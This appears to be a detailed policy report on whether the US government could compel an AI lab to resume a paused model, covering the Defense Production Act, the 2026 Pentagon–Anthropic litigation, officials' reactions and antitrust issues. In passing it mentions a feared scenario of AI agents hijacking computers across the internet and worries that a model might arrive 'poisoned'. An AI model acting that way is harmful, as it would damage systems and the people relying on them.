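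His closest comparison is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a New York magistrate judge refused, saying the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer." The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. But a court might be just as reluctant to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

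#### Constitutional objections

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. Rozenshtein considers a lab ordered to retrain its model without safeguards. If training decisions are editorial choices, such an order might force the lab to express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices were skeptical about how far that protection extends. Scholars disagree about whether it covers training a model.

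A lab that had only delayed training would have a weaker speech claim, because an order to train the next model, with whatever safeguards the lab chose, would not dictate any values. The lab's main objection would be that the model might be dangerous, and the First Amendment has little bearing on that objection.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, which could make an override expensive but would not forbid it. The Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude would not help the company itself, but its researchers could quit, and the government could not lawfully force them to stay. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, connects the limits of coercion to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people have not written down. Even if a president won in court, the lab could still lose its best staff.

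#### Which argument is better

The lab has the better argument about a model it has not started to train. To side with the government, a court would have to read "services" as covering open-ended research and set aside the ordinary rule on refusals, both without clear words from Congress. The government has a much stronger case for a withdrawn model that the lab could restart in an afternoon. The arguments are more evenly matched for a finished model that the lab has never sold.

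These odds could change if the lab had promised the next model in a contract. The president would then be requiring the lab to do work it had agreed to, which is closer to the ordinary use of Title I. No published defense agreement includes such a promise.

Enforcement would also be awkward, because a judge can see whether a model is running but would find it hard to tell whether researchers were making a real effort to train a new one. The lab could take up to 15 working days, or three weeks, to answer a rated order, which is half the length of the six-week delay Anthropic announced in 2026. Rozenshtein, citing Bullock, expects that a company facing a formal order would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it, which a court can sometimes do within days. A short delay could easily end before the courts settled the dispute, while an indefinite pause would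 give the government much more time to litigate.

Officials may be able to make a company comply without winning in court or even issuing an order. Baker wrote that "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" in some cases, because a company may give way in private talks. Lawfare reported that Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026, then turned to a supply-chain designation instead. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that blacklisting one company would show many others what the government was willing to do. A lab could give in to such a threat over a withdrawn model because it might well lose in court. It could more easily resist a threat to compel a new training run, since its lawyers would know the government's case was uncertain.

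## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic is the only frontier lab to have publicly faced a threat under the Defense Production Act. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted the company to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, its main family of models. When Anthropic refused, the government banned its products and tried to cut it off from defense contractors. The lawsuits that followed put private emails, internal memos and sworn statements on the public record, making this the best-documented attempt by a US security agency to make a lab drop a limit it set for itself.

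### From 25 pages of restrictions to two

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic later built a version for them called Claude Gov. The terms of use let the military analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of weapons that kill without human oversight.

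The Pentagon worked under those two prohibitions without complaint. While they were in force, it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Senior officials later said, in the New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Anthropic had presented them with 25 pages of restrictions, and that several contentious months had reduced these to two. According to the court record, the restrictions were terms that the Pentagon wanted removed, not new demands, and Anthropic agreed to drop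 most of them. On either account, Anthropic had dropped nearly all of its restrictions by February.

Amodei defended the two remaining limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, between December and March. He argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible things "existing law was not written to address" and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He wrote in January that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, including their "failure modes", not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

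### The ultimatum and the ban

Amodei met Hegseth at the Pentagon on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a sworn statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors who had never raised those concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

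He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

On February 26 Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. Trump wrote that if the company was not helpful during that period, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply", with civil and criminal consequences.

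About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. He also announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two limits.

On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. On March 4, as Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. They did not reach a deal, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CTV News reported that no American company had publicly received this designation before.

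Hegseth had threatened to override Anthropic but chose to punish it commercially instead. The Pentagon canceled its agreement with the company, which was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's value. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about working with it. An agency whose awards are too small to sway a lab can therefore still seriously harm it by threatening its other customers, though Anthropic did not give in.

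### Two lawsuits and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Hegseth had relied on both of the statutes that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The designation under the 2018 supply-chain law |
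| First ruling | March 26: suspended all three | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest known position | Still in effect after the September ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

In April the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted by Fox News.

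In California, Judge Rita Lin found in August that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing them. She ruled that this retaliation violated the First Amendment and that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond. She read the statute the Pentagon had invoked as covering covert sabotage, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. But Lin rejected one constitutional claim against Trump's order and stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI vendor.

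Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the Washington ruling a month later, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). They also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the law covers.

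Both rulings can stand because the cases concern different statutes and orders. The Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on contractors. Most of the agencies that acted on Trump's order cannot enforce that order either. Klare wrote in September that many federal agencies still used Claude.

The law may change again. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full appeals court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

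### The Air Force's order and the NSA's exception

In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors in writing that all the software they used for weapons and control systems had to be free of Anthropic products by September 1, or they would risk their Pentagon business. That deadline is 180 days after March 5, the date the district court gives for the Pentagon's removal order.

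Within a month, the Air Force told the same companies to "stand by". It said they did not have to remove Anthropic's products "at this time", but that the instruction might change again depending on the litigation. A Pentagon official called the new guidance temporary.

The Times attributed the back-and-forth to Hegseth wanting to punish a company deeply embedded in the defense industry without handicapping the military. That may be right, but the mention of litigation suggests a simpler explanation. Both courts were about to rule, and the Air Force may not have wanted contractors to spend money on a removal that a judge could soon make unnecessary.

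Other evidence suggests that much of the military could manage without Claude. Officials said in August that close to 100% of the systems that had used Claude Gov had switched to other frontier models, and that Maven had stopped using Anthropic's tools. A Lockheed spokesperson expected "minimal impacts" because the company did not depend on any single language model. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

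Mythos was much harder to replace. Anthropic announced it on April 7, about a month after the designation, so the Pentagon's own ban now covered a model that might be the strongest cyberweapon anyone had yet built. A former official told the Times that "panic set in". Despite the ban, the NSA kept using versions of the model to test the military's network defenses and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

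The NSA was also testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. That work was at risk when a former senior official called shutting down Mythos "unilateral disarmament". The phrase implies that Mythos was a weapon, which the United States would have given up while China was perhaps months from having its own version. This was one anonymous person's opinion, but the NSA's conduct is consistent with it. Someone who sees a model as a weapon would object to losing it for almost any reason, including its maker's safety concerns.

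Anthropic's cooperation made the exception easy. According to the court record, the company briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving outsiders access, later extended access to government partners, and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national-security customers. The NSA therefore needed only its own government's permission to keep using the model, and never had to deal with a refusal from Anthropic.

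### The Pentagon's argument

Hegseth's main point was that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its products. He told Amodei that Raytheon does not dictate which adversaries the military can use its missiles against. Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces, and voters can remove the officials who command them, but Anthropic is not elected. A supplier that can rule out a lawful use has a share in military decisions without being accountable for the results.

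An AI supplier also has more influence than a missile maker. A lab keeps producing new versions of its product, and the buyer cannot easily tell what has changed. Michael warned in his memo of having to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". At the May hearing, Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

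Michael gave two examples of what worried him. He said Anthropic's leaders had indicated in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander in combat cannot wait for a phone call. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. A commander who hears that a supplier dislikes the mission has reason to wonder whether the tool will work next time.

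After Lin's ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline to do business with it, but objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology."

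### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic objected to the Pentagon's use of a law written to be used against saboteurs. When Congress passed the law, the examples it considered were Kaspersky, a Russian software company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists ordinary ways to do so, such as ending a contract for convenience or having a prime contractor drop a subcontractor.

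The lawyers also argued that Anthropic could not do what the Pentagon feared. Once Claude runs on classified military systems, the company cannot monitor its use, change it or turn it off. Anthropic's limits on use existed only in the contract. They added that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing about them in public.

They also found the government's conduct inconsistent. The Pentagon had known about the limits for more than a year, and it kept using Claude for months after declaring an urgent danger. Hegseth had also proposed treating Claude as essential to national defense days before he called Anthropic a threat.

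In the two examples, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use its executive had asked about.

#### Weighing the two

The Pentagon has a strong case that it can refuse a supplier's conditions, and Anthropic agreed that it can. Its claim about sabotage is much weaker. In March, Michael swore that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. He dropped that claim a week later, and the government's lawyers later relied on the risk that a future version would arrive already "poisoned". But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it. The appeals court majority thought the Pentagon should judge the remaining uncertainty, while Lin thought nothing supported the sabotage claim except a dislike of the company.

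The comparison with Raytheon fits Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance. A missile maker tells the military what its missile cannot reliably do, and Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability. His objection to surveillance was partly about reliability too, but he also believed that existing law had not caught up with AI. That is a question for Congress, so Hegseth had a better case for refusing to let a company settle it.

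### How closely a limit on use resembles a pause

Much as a lab does in a safety pause, Anthropic judged that its model was not fit for a purpose and kept to that judgment when doing so became expensive. Hegseth found the concerns understandable but would not let the company decide. He would probably object at least as strongly if a supplier ruled out every use of a model already in service, since he would not let Anthropic rule out two.

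#### Withdrawing a model

The Pentagon's own reasoning also focused on continued supply. The main danger in Michael's memo was that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". When Trump threatened to "make them comply", he was warning Anthropic not to stop helping before the agencies had replaced its products. This was the closest he came in the dispute to threatening to override a withdrawal.

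Anthropic did not want to leave, so nobody found out whether he meant it. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised to supply models and engineering support at nominal cost for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. The dispute is therefore good evidence of how officials react to the prospect of a withdrawal, but not of how they would react to an actual one.

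An actual attempt to withdraw a faulty model might have worked differently than either side suggested. Anthropic could not turn off the copies of Claude Gov on military systems, so it could only have asked the Pentagon to stop using them, refused further support or offered a replacement. If officials had disagreed about the danger, they could have kept using the faulty model without forcing the company to do anything. The government would need to compel a lab only if the lab served the model from its own machines.

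The reason for the withdrawal might matter, but the two courts' rulings support opposite conclusions about this. If Lin is right, officials punished Anthropic mainly for embarrassing them in public. A lab that privately showed the Pentagon evidence of a dangerous fault could then expect better treatment, especially as officials would have their own reasons to distrust the model.

Under the appeals court majority's reasoning, doubts about reliability can justify excluding a company even when it has been open about its terms. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic objects that this gives the defense secretary power over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection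 in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A lab that withdrew a model over a serious defect would be admitting that its product was unreliable, so its good intentions might not protect it from a designation under this ruling.

#### Compulsion and dependence

Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic but did not, and the public record does not show why. He may have expected to lose in court, or preferred a punishment that other companies would notice. He also believed he had alternatives, as he told Amodei on February 24. He was mostly right about Claude, which the Pentagon replaced in about six months.

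The Mythos case better shows what happens when no substitute exists. The government's dependence on the model limited the punishment, and officials made an exception to their own ban instead of compelling anyone. But they could be flexible because Anthropic was willing to supply the model. If the company had withdrawn Mythos over a safety problem, the same dependence could have led officials to negotiate patiently or to return to the Defense Production Act. The officials who spoke of panic and disarmament seem unlikely to have waited long.

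#### Delaying the next model

The dispute provides much less evidence about a training delay. The two sides argued about what the military could do with a model it already had, and in the public record of the talks, the Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to build the next one sooner. The Pentagon's ban covered Anthropic's future models as well as its current ones. By the summer, the government was arguing in court that new versions were the main source of danger, not that they were arriving too slowly.

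Hegseth's main complaint does not apply to a pause either. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", but postponing a training run does not interfere with those decisions. A delay also affects every customer equally, so officials would find it harder to portray as a refusal to serve the armed forces.

An official angry about a delay might still be tempted to use the September ruling, which shows that the Pentagon can designate a company that has not sabotaged anything. The official would have to argue that a lab's slowness in building a future model made its existing products a risk to military systems. That argument would be difficult to support even under the majority's broad reading of the law, which depended on doubts about how Claude would perform in use.

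## What officials said when a slowdown was proposed

Hegseth and Anthropic fought over a model the military already had, but officials have also spoken publicly about slowing the development of new ones. They did so mainly in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026, after people in the industry proposed it. How much a remark reveals depends on the speaker's power over the labs, what he thought would slow down (military use, one company's work or the whole industry), and whether he mentioned forcing a company to do anything.

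| Speaker | Date | Subject of the remark | Forcing a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Sherman, Pentagon chief information officer | May 2023 | A six-month pause by the agencies and by industry | Not mentioned |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | November 2024 | A national program to speed up the whole industry | Priority ratings for AI supplies |
| Vice President JD Vance | February and May 2025 | Regulation, then a national pause | Not mentioned |
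| President Trump | September 13, 2026 | The national lead over China | Not mentioned |
| House Speaker Mike Johnson | September 13, 2026 | A moratorium or a hurried law | Opposed hurried regulation |
| David Sacks, outside adviser to Trump | September 13, 2026 | The labs' own choice to slow down | Said labs needed nobody's permission |
| Troy Meink, Air Force secretary | September 2026 | The national race in AI | Not mentioned |
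| The Pentagon's top AI officer | September 2026 | Calls for a slowdown in general | Not mentioned |

No official in the table said the government would make a paused company resume. Most were rejecting something much larger than a pause by one company.

### The open letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on March 22, 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. The signers asked AI labs to pause training for six months and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree. They did not ask anyone to stop using existing AI, and they wrote that they were not calling for a pause in AI development generally.

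President Biden did not take up the proposal. On April 4 he said that it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous and that companies had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. In July his administration obtained voluntary promises about testing and security from seven companies. None of the promises required a company to wait before training a larger model.

On May 24, 2023, John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told an intelligence conference in St. Louis that he knew some people had "advocated for taking a knee for six months". He answered, "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community." *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reports that he thought neither the public nor the private sector should stop, because China or Russia might take the lead.

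Sherman's "No" covered only the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The signers had addressed the labs and asked nothing of his department. He went further in his remark about the private sector, but he was warning about consequences, and as a chief information officer he had no authority over what OpenAI trained. He also said the United States could develop military AI "correctly with our democratic values", so he thought it could move quickly and still be careful.

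No lab stopped in response to the letter, so officials never had to decide what to do about a lab that did. OpenAI came closest to a pause, though by accident. Altman had said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, and Sherman did not complain about this in the remarks Demarest reported.

Amodei did not support the letter's proposal either. In 2026 he wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then", because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

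### A Manhattan Project, Paris and nuclear weapons

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on China, asked Congress, as its first recommendation, to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people at every mental task. The commissioners proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. They also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act.

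This is the closest any of these proposals came to compulsion. But a priority rating only puts a buyer's orders ahead of others, so by itself it would not have made a lab start a training run, and labs could have declined the contracts. The original Manhattan Project also relied on companies that agreed to take part, such as DuPont, which built plutonium plants for a fee of one dollar.

The commission only advises Congress, and its recommendation did not address labs that wanted to wait. Joining the recommended program could have left a lab with less freedom to pause than it has under its current defense agreements, because it might have promised the government a future model. A lab that stayed out would have had no new obligations, but it would have faced a well-funded competitor.

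On February 11, 2025, Vice President Vance told an audience that included many foreign leaders at an AI summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and advised governments to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules. He was criticizing regulators, particularly in Europe, and companies that might use regulation against smaller rivals. Neither criticism would have applied to a lab that delayed its own model without asking for any rules.

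Vance was less certain when asked about stopping. In May 2025 Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might keep going. This answer is more useful than the Paris speech because it concerns the kind of danger that might make a lab pause. He treated the pause as a difficult national decision and did not rule it out.

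When CIA Director Ratcliffe compared AI capabilities with "digital nuclear weapons", he was describing what the technology can do, not how fast anyone should build it. American nuclear history offers precedents for several policies: the government raced to build the bomb, Congress put the production of nuclear material under government ownership in 1946, and later presidents negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Government ownership should worry a lab more than the other two, because an official who took the comparison literally might conclude that no company should control the pace of such work, whether it wanted to go faster or slower.

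### Amodei's proposal of September 2026

According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed the July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier". On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow down.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

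His plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the sort of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
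3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how each side could verify them.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models. The first step of his proposal would not slow a lab down unless the evaluators found something wrong. The second step is a coordinated slowdown, and many of the replies make more sense as answers to it than to the first. Altman and Musk said the same day that they shared his concerns.

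### Replies from Trump, Johnson and Sacks

Reporters asked Trump about the warnings on September 13 at his golf resort in Ireland. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He was more accommodating in his next sentence, saying "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that". He then blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising fears about things he said would not happen.

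TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that Trump ruled out slowing down as "non-negotiable", but that wording is TechRadar's, and the remarks Duster quotes are less absolute. In them, Trump rejected the alarm and wanted to protect the national lead, but he left room for safety measures. He did not mention any company's plans or threaten anyone who slowed down.

Johnson told CNN the same day that there should be no moratorium, because "China will overlap us." He argued that the country would lose the race if Congress hurried into an emergency session to regulate AI. He wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. A lab that pauses on its own, without a ban covering every lab, is doing roughly what he asked companies to do. He did not say whether he would approve of such a pause if it lasted a year.

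Only Sacks directly addressed whether a single company could choose to slow down. He had left his White House post in March and by September was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He told the labs to "go ahead" and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote, and added that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, "I support your decision to be responsible."

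Sacks's support for a slowdown had conditions, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He opposed suspending antitrust law for the labs and creating a government approval process that would replace product liability, the rules that make companies pay for harm their products cause. He also questioned METR's independence and suspected that the labs were partly protecting themselves, because a cyberattack carried out with their products could expose them to huge claims.

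Sacks would have supported even a self-interested pause, because the system he prefers is working if liability makes a lab hold back a dangerous model. What he posted is good evidence that a prominent supporter of fast AI development saw no conflict between winning the race and letting a lab slow itself down. It is much weaker evidence of what a general or an agency head would do, since Sacks no longer worked full-time in the White House and a member of an advisory council cannot commit the Pentagon to a policy.

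Trump moved closer to Sacks's position 16 days later, when he signed the White House accord with the heads of the main companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes its voluntary steps. Companies would set up "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

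Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He also promised that the government would not limit AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development* (2026). That promise does not cover limits a company sets for itself. If an auditor reported that a lab's controls were failing, the board committee might well decide to delay the next model, and Trump would have some difficulty objecting after his remark about self-policing. Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

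### The Pentagon's replies

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably among the most important things the United States had to do, militarily and economically, and that it must not lose. *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, relayed his remarks from Politico. It summarized the Defense Department's position as a refusal to slow AI development, including military AI, because US adversaries would gain ground.

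About a week later, the Pentagon's top AI officer said of the calls for a slowdown that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reported. A former official had already used the phrase "unilateral disarmament" about Mythos, where it fits better, because disarming means giving up a weapon you already have, which a training delay doesn't require.

"Unilateral" could refer to one country acting without China or to one company acting without its competitors. The calls in the news that week were for action across the industry, so the officer probably meant the country. If the officer also meant single companies, this would be the only September reply to oppose a lab's own decision. Even then, calling a decision wrong is at most public pressure, which is two steps below override on the scale of official responses.

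Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, said a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages systems would threaten the Pentagon as much as any other organization. In his view, the department is good at assessing risks but had so far avoided assessing this one. His point applies directly to misalignment, because a commander gains nothing from receiving a model early if it attacks the wrong network.

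### Whether labs may slow down together

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a standard example is a deal among competitors to produce less or delay production. Courts have been unreceptive to the defense that competition is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

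Amodei wrote that for antitrust reasons it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable" the labs' discussions, in a passage quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile opinion column. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's. They argue that a slowdown could shortchange paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

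The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Several executives can say publicly that they share a concern without making one, and companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. But each further step toward coordination increases the legal risk. If the labs settled on a common limit or a common date for resuming, the plaintiffs could prove an agreement.

Sacks told the labs to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If competing labs literally agreed with each other not to build it, they would need the antitrust protection he had refused them. He may have meant only that each lab should decide independently, which the Sherman Act allows.

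Some critics of the industry also oppose an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request a ruse, though they propose a way to structure safety talks among the labs in the meantime. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a few leading companies could use talks about pace to protect their position. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not plan to challenge an arrangement, but private plaintiffs could still sue. The Defense Production Act's antitrust defense would help against those suits, but only if the Trump administration approved the labs' agreement.

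The government can therefore obstruct a coordinated slowdown by doing nothing. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, and that risk alone might lead company lawyers to advise against a joint plan. But antitrust law is a poor tool for overriding a lab's decision to slow down. Even if a court forbade the labs from coordinating and made them pay damages, each lab could still decide by itself to delay its next model.

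### The China argument

Nearly every official who opposed a slowdown mentioned China. The strongest version of the argument does not assume that AI is harmless.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Amodei said it was rational for the United States and China to keep pushing because AI has so much economic and military value. He called the claim that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down "absolutely correct". He attached the condition that nobody had yet produced very strong evidence of danger.

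The American lead is also short, about six months by the administration's estimate. If all the American labs worked at half speed while the Chinese labs kept their pace, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear within a year. Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work. If only the American labs slowed down by that much, they would end up six to 18 months behind.

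Developers whom American officials cannot inspect would then build the dangerous systems anyway. Amodei himself wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. A lead also gives a country time to be careful when its models become most dangerous, and a country that uses up its lead early, on weaker models, will not have that time.

Officials also have an economic motive, separate from security. About 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. A president who feared a crash would have reason to dislike a long slowdown.

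One reply is that America's lead over China depends on more than the speed of American labs. Chhabra (2025), a former Biden White House official who now works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. He thought his former administration had acted too slowly to protect the lead. Anthropic likewise describes computing power as the most important ingredient in frontier AI and the democracies' main advantage. If tighter export controls added six months to the lead, American labs could slow down by six months and still have the same lead as before.

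That reply helps, but it has drawbacks for anyone who wants a slowdown now. Controls take time to work, and neither Chhabra nor Anthropic offered them as a reason to slow down, since both wanted the lead to grow. The danger may also be smaller than the simple arithmetic above suggests, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if American labs advanced more slowly.

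Lifland, an analyst at the AI Futures Project, accepts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. So he wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.

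Lifland's plan depends on China being willing to negotiate, and Beijing's first response was discouraging. According to TechRadar, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered the calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". But he was objecting at least partly to Amodei's portrayal of China as a danger, and the two governments later discussed AI. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that restrictions by one company or country would be hard to maintain until China, the United States and the labs were "all sitting at the same table".

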